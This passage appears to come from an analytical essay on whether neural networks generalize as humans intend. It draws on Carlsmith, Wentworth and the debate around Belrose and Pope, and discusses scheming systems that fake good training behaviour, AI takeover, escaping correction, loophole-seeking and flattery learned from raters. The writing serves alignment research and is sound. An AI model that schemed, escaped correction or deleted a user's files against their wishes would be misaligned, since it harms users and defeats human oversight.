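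The liveliest dispute was over the essay's claim that deep learning strongly favours networks that "generalize the way humans want", because it would otherwise have no economic use. A critic objected that a network's biases almost certainly have nothing to do with what anyone wants, and that people have instead become good at guessing how networks will generalize. For example, developers might notice that a network fails at night because it was trained only on daytime photographs, and fix it by adding night scenes and retraining. They would have guessed the network's biases correctly without making them any more human.

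A defender read the sentence as a claim about evidence. On this reading, the usefulness of deep learning is a sign that it tends to generalize as people want, just as someone's usual routes home tend to be short because otherwise that person would have chosen other routes. The critic replied that one could equally say that the laws of ballistics favour projectiles landing on their targets, since otherwise nobody would use artillery. The critic thought it less misleading to say that gunners understand projectiles well enough to aim them, and added that if a proposed new route home looks very long on the map, the shortness of the old routes is weak evidence that it is short.

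The critic has the stronger case. Image networks were useful for years even though they classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, so a network can be useful without making human-like choices when cues conflict. People also tend to keep the applications that work and abandon the others, which makes networks' generalization look closer to what people want than it is. But "nothing to do with what anyone wants" is too strong a description of how a language model generalizes, because its pretraining text is full of human judgments about what matters.

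In a reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith questioned how much one success of this kind reveals about another. Suppose Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows only that Bob ate out on Saturday might reasonably guess that he ate Chinese food. On another day Bob played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly predicted the cinema, but that is little reason to change the guess about dinner. Similarly, networks' success at addition shows that their biases favour addition over memorization. To conclude that they also favour honest motives over scheming, one needs to know what the two preferences have in common.

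### Brains, bears and a shared world

The defenders of the disputed sentence gave three reasons to expect deep learning to generalize as people want. They argued that people designed the architectures to work well, that human brains and neural networks work on similar principles, and that both learn from the same world.

But designers judge an architecture by scores such as its error on held-out data. A schemer would also score well, so choosing architectures this way does little to rule out schemers. The defenders were not convinced that scheming is compatible with good scores, and they saw no reason to think scheming likely even if it is.

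The appeal to brains is the weakest of the three. A human brain is far more like the brain of a bear or a psychopath than like any artificial network, and nobody would trust a bear to extend their intentions. One response was that brains and networks are similar in a more abstract way, since both start out partly random and learn through many small, local changes. But bears' brains learn that way too, so this can't explain why a network would share human intentions in particular.

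The third reason is the best supported. Language models, unlike bears, learn from human writing, and from more of it than any person could read. Changing the training data also made some of the largest differences in earlier experiments, such as those with repainted photographs. But the psychopath example remains a problem. A psychopath grows up among humans, speaks a human language and would presumably extend the word "dax" much as anyone else does, yet gives less weight to other people's interests. Someone can therefore share nearly all the human biases about words and categories without sharing the usual concern for others.

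### Could 99% of biases be the wrong 99%?

In another online exchange, about whether AI systems will learn to deceive their trainers, participants disagreed about what texture bias shows. One side attributed the bias to data, mainly the random cropping of training photographs. On this view, networks generalize differently from people largely because they are trained on images that differ from what people see.

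The other side answered that neither data nor biases alone can explain a result, because changing either one while holding the other fixed could produce almost any policy. Since people and networks both generalize successfully, they must share a good deal of simplicity bias. But that bias doesn't give a system its developers' goals. Even if people and networks shared 99% of their biases, the shared biases might just be the ones any successful learner needs.

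Hermann and colleagues' results support a weaker version of the claim about data. Data and training methods can move a network much closer to the human choice, but cropping alone doesn't explain the gap between networks and people.

Nobody has measured the 99%, and it isn't clear how one would count biases. "Only simplicity" also looks wrong as a description of pretrained models. Text-davinci-002 classified reviews by opinion rather than punctuation, although a rule about punctuation is hardly more complicated. Newer vision-language models ranked changes to a dax in much the same order as people. Simplicity alone predicts neither result, but learning from human text and pictures might produce both.

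A narrower form of the objection still holds. Knowing what percentage of human biases a network shares tells us little about whether it will extend human intentions unless we also know which biases it lacks. A network could generalize as people do in a hundred ways but differ on whether to do what the user meant or what the user will reward. That one difference could affect almost everything the network does, while a difference in how broadly it applies the made-up word "dax" might never matter.

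### Concepts that the world supplies

People and networks wouldn't need the same biases if they could arrive at the same concepts from different starting points. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth suggests that the world has natural abstractions, summaries so useful for prediction that many kinds of learner will find them. A tree, for instance, contains an enormous number of cells, but someone who knows its species, height and position can predict most of what matters about it from a distance. If so, any capable learner would have something like the concept "tree", and a few labelled examples would be enough to pick it out.

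On this account, data and usefulness determine how a learner groups things, a role Quine gave to an inherited sense of similarity. Goodman's puzzle also becomes less threatening, because a learner that groups things by "grue" has to remember a date that doesn't help it predict anything, at least until that date arrives.

Language models provide some support. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), argues that pretraining on human text probably gives a network concepts such as "helpfulness" and "honesty" before developers start to shape its conduct. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made people want to maximize their genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept. Researchers also often find representations inside networks that people can interpret, though Carlsmith notes that these may just be the easiest ones to find.

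*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* takes evolution as the better guide. Natural selection favoured eating what helped people survive and reproduce, but people did not come to want whatever food they believed would help them do that. The essay predicts that AI systems will likewise come to care about odd correlates of the training signal rather than what developers ask for or train for.

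A network that learns human concepts from the world could still fail to extend human intentions. "What is true" and "what the person marking the answer will approve" are both useful for predicting human behaviour, so a capable network would probably learn both. If its training examples fit both, they don't determine which one it will act on. The network could have the concept of truth without preferring to use it, as happened with the RoBERTa models and grammar.

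Some concepts also follow more clearly from the world than others. People could notice trees even without a word for them. "Fair" and "offensive" depend much more on people, who disagree about them. Even for daxes, the world doesn't determine how much bending is too much. Wentworth gave the whole approach low odds of success. It seems more promising as an explanation of how a network could understand a request than of why the network would carry it out.

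### Steering with data

Developers may not need networks that share their biases if they can correct the results. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much correction this would take. Suppose a learner is choosing between the intended rule and one rival, and sees examples on which they disagree. If it assumes that one label in twenty is wrong, each correct label multiplies the odds of the intended rule by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19.

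| Starting odds | Examples needed for odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the intended rule |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 in favour | 2 |
| Even | 2 |
| 10 to 1 against | 3 |
| 1,000 to 1 against | 4 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 against | 7 |

An ideal learner, then, needs only a few more examples to overcome even a very unhelpful bias. Real networks can be harder to correct. Text-davinci-002 often kept using the feature it was biased toward after examples had ruled that feature out, and the agent in the cheese maze was slow to stop heading for the top right corner.

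CoinRun is a more encouraging case, because moving the coin in a few training levels made a large difference. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that nobody could have been sure of this beforehand. An astronomical number of strange policies would also have collected the coin in those levels and ignored it elsewhere. The network didn't learn one of them, presumably because "go to the coin" was simpler. Steering with data therefore still relies on some shared biases, because after the examples rule out the obvious rival, training must still favor the intended rule over the strange ones. But this may require little more than a shared bias toward simplicity.

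The table also works only if someone has thought of the rival rule and knows which examples would count against it. This was easy for the coin but not for emergent misalignment, which surprised even safety researchers. Parents understand very little about how their children generalize, yet most children grow up with roughly human values, partly because they inherit human biases and live among people. A developer whose model has less in common with people needs to know more about how it generalizes.

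Scheming would defeat this method altogether. A scheming system gives the intended answer to every training example in order to pass, so adding examples doesn't make scheming less probable relative to honesty. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is one, as it was for green circles and purple diamonds.

The informative example may also come too late. Developers can correct a classifier after its first mistake, but they may not get that chance with a powerful system that uses its first mistake to escape correction. Even the critic who made the ballistics comparison thought that nobody understands networks nearly as well as gunners in 1850 understood cannon.

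### How human does a safe system have to be?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should count on such corrections. As Carlsmith summarizes their case, current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. The world that best satisfies those drives will have almost no value to people. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so building one would be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, which gives it a lasting reason to seek more matter and energy.

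Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts much of this. Current systems may well have strange motives, and a system that pursues slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power would probably leave little that people value. But Carlsmith argues that this is a reason not to build such a system. Developers could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, which would leave more room for error.

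A system that tries to bring about the best possible future needs the right idea of "best", because it will pursue that idea as far as it can, but a system that rejects any action it classifies as a lie needs only a concept of lying that works on the actions it actually considers. To show that this concept needn't be exactly the human one, Carlsmith imagines two systems that were both honest in training. One values honesty and the other values "schmonesty", which gives the same answers in training but differs in certain other cases. As in the dax puzzle, both concepts fit the same examples. The second system's different concept matters only if the system encounters a case where the two concepts disagree and the disagreement is dangerous.

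A system with alien motives will therefore not necessarily be catastrophic. Carlsmith's plan would work if such a system still obeyed on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, or if it disobeyed there only in harmless ways. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes on altered pictures that would fool no person, but they recognize cats well enough for most purposes, including cats unlike those in training. Carlsmith sees no clear difference in principle between picking out pictures of cats and picking out actions that follow an instruction, provided that the training labels are accurate and the system isn't scheming.

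Small errors in a system's concepts matter more, however, if the system also searches for the most effective action. Suppose it avoids lying but fails to recognize one lie in a thousand. Someone who checks random statements will rarely find such a lie. But if the system considers 10,000 lies that would help with its task, it will fail to recognize about ten of them, and its aversion to lying won't stop it from telling those. Pressure to get results may therefore lead the system to seek out its own errors, which doesn't happen when a classifier labels ordinary cat pictures.

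Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor", because a system barred from one harmful route takes the most similar route still open. The problem would apply to human-like systems too. On the classic argument for AI risk, even a system with ideal human ethics would take over the world if it could find a way that broke none of its principles. Carlsmith therefore relies partly on restricting what a system can do, so that its motives don't have to block every harmful route.

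Good behaviour in today's systems is also evidence about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easier. Carlsmith thinks that if future systems followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, people could safely get a great deal of useful work from them, including research on how to make their successors safe.

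Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human systems from seeking power. Alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new situation, and the plan depends on such predictions because nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real opportunity to take over. Developers would have to study it on safe inputs and infer how it would behave on dangerous ones. If they knew that it classified actions just as people do, they could predict its behavior by considering how they would classify the same actions. Otherwise they need another reason to trust their predictions, and the forecasts of fine-tuning described earlier are not yet accurate enough to provide one.

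### Knowing what was meant

A system can also understand an intention perfectly and not act on it. Carlsmith borrows an old phrase for this, the genie that "knows but doesn't care". The assistant clearing out the folder might delete the half-finished report because training had rewarded it for freeing space, even though it knew its user would want to keep the report.

Most of the experiments on daxes, number games and grammar concern the first step, working out what someone meant. Shared biases help directly with this step, but capable models are often good at it without them. For example, o3 could state the intended rule for most ConceptARC puzzles, although it used other rules for many of its correct answers.

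The second step depends on what training made the system pursue. Human biases about categories don't help much if the training examples reward the wrong thing. If the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer flattery, the model will learn to flatter even if it understands honesty and flattery as well as any person does. In a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett called this sort of mistake a more plausible route to scheming than those described by counting arguments, since developers might reward schemers by accident. Barnett also argued that systems "as aligned as humans" would probably scheme often, since politicians misrepresent their values to win votes, but expected society to limit the damage.

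The two steps may not be fully separate in language models. Carlsmith argues that a network that already has the concept of honesty when its later training begins is more likely to develop motives built from that concept. The persona selection model suggests a similar link, in which a network adopts the motives of characters in its training text. This would make its motives more human-like, but it would matter a great deal which human they resembled.

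### When shared biases are worth having

Shared biases are neither sufficient nor, in general, necessary for AI to extend human intentions. They are not sufficient because a system can have them and still pursue something other than what its user meant. They are not generally necessary because "schmonesty" might never diverge from honesty in practice, an informative example can correct a bias, and even the alchemist who grouped metals in the opposite way could learn from the chemist. A system can also ask questions to find out what its biases would have got wrong. It does need to aim to find out and follow the person's intention, but it could do that even if its habits of perception were quite unlike a human's.

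Shared biases help most in cases that nobody foresaw. Users can't write instructions for these cases and developers can't add them to the training data, so the system will extend its examples according to its own biases. If those are close to the user's, the result will probably be acceptable. Otherwise, the user depends on luck or on being able to undo it. How much this benefit matters depends on the stakes. A system that departs from the intended extension once in 10,000 requests will do so about a hundred times in a million. That rate is excellent for sorting photographs, but it would be terrible if any of the hundred mistakes were irreversible.

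Shared biases are probably needed most where people have no answer to check against, because more data and later correction can help less there. Carlsmith took up one such area in a January 2026 essay on human-like philosophy. Suppose a user asks a system what people owe to future generations, or how to apply a familiar principle in a world its authors never imagined. There may be no fact that would correct a strange answer, as there is when a classifier mislabels a cat. The intended extension is something like the view people would reach if they thought about the question carefully. A system that weighed considerations differently from humans could give a coherent answer that they would never accept.

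People can trust a system too much when it only partly generalizes the way they do. After watching it extend a hundred requests as they would have, they will expect the same of the next one and check it less, whereas they would stay alert with a plainly alien system. The alchemist study found that networks with intermediate agreement with people learned worst from a few examples. Trust may follow a similar pattern, in which the most dangerous system resembles people closely enough that its users stop looking for the differences.
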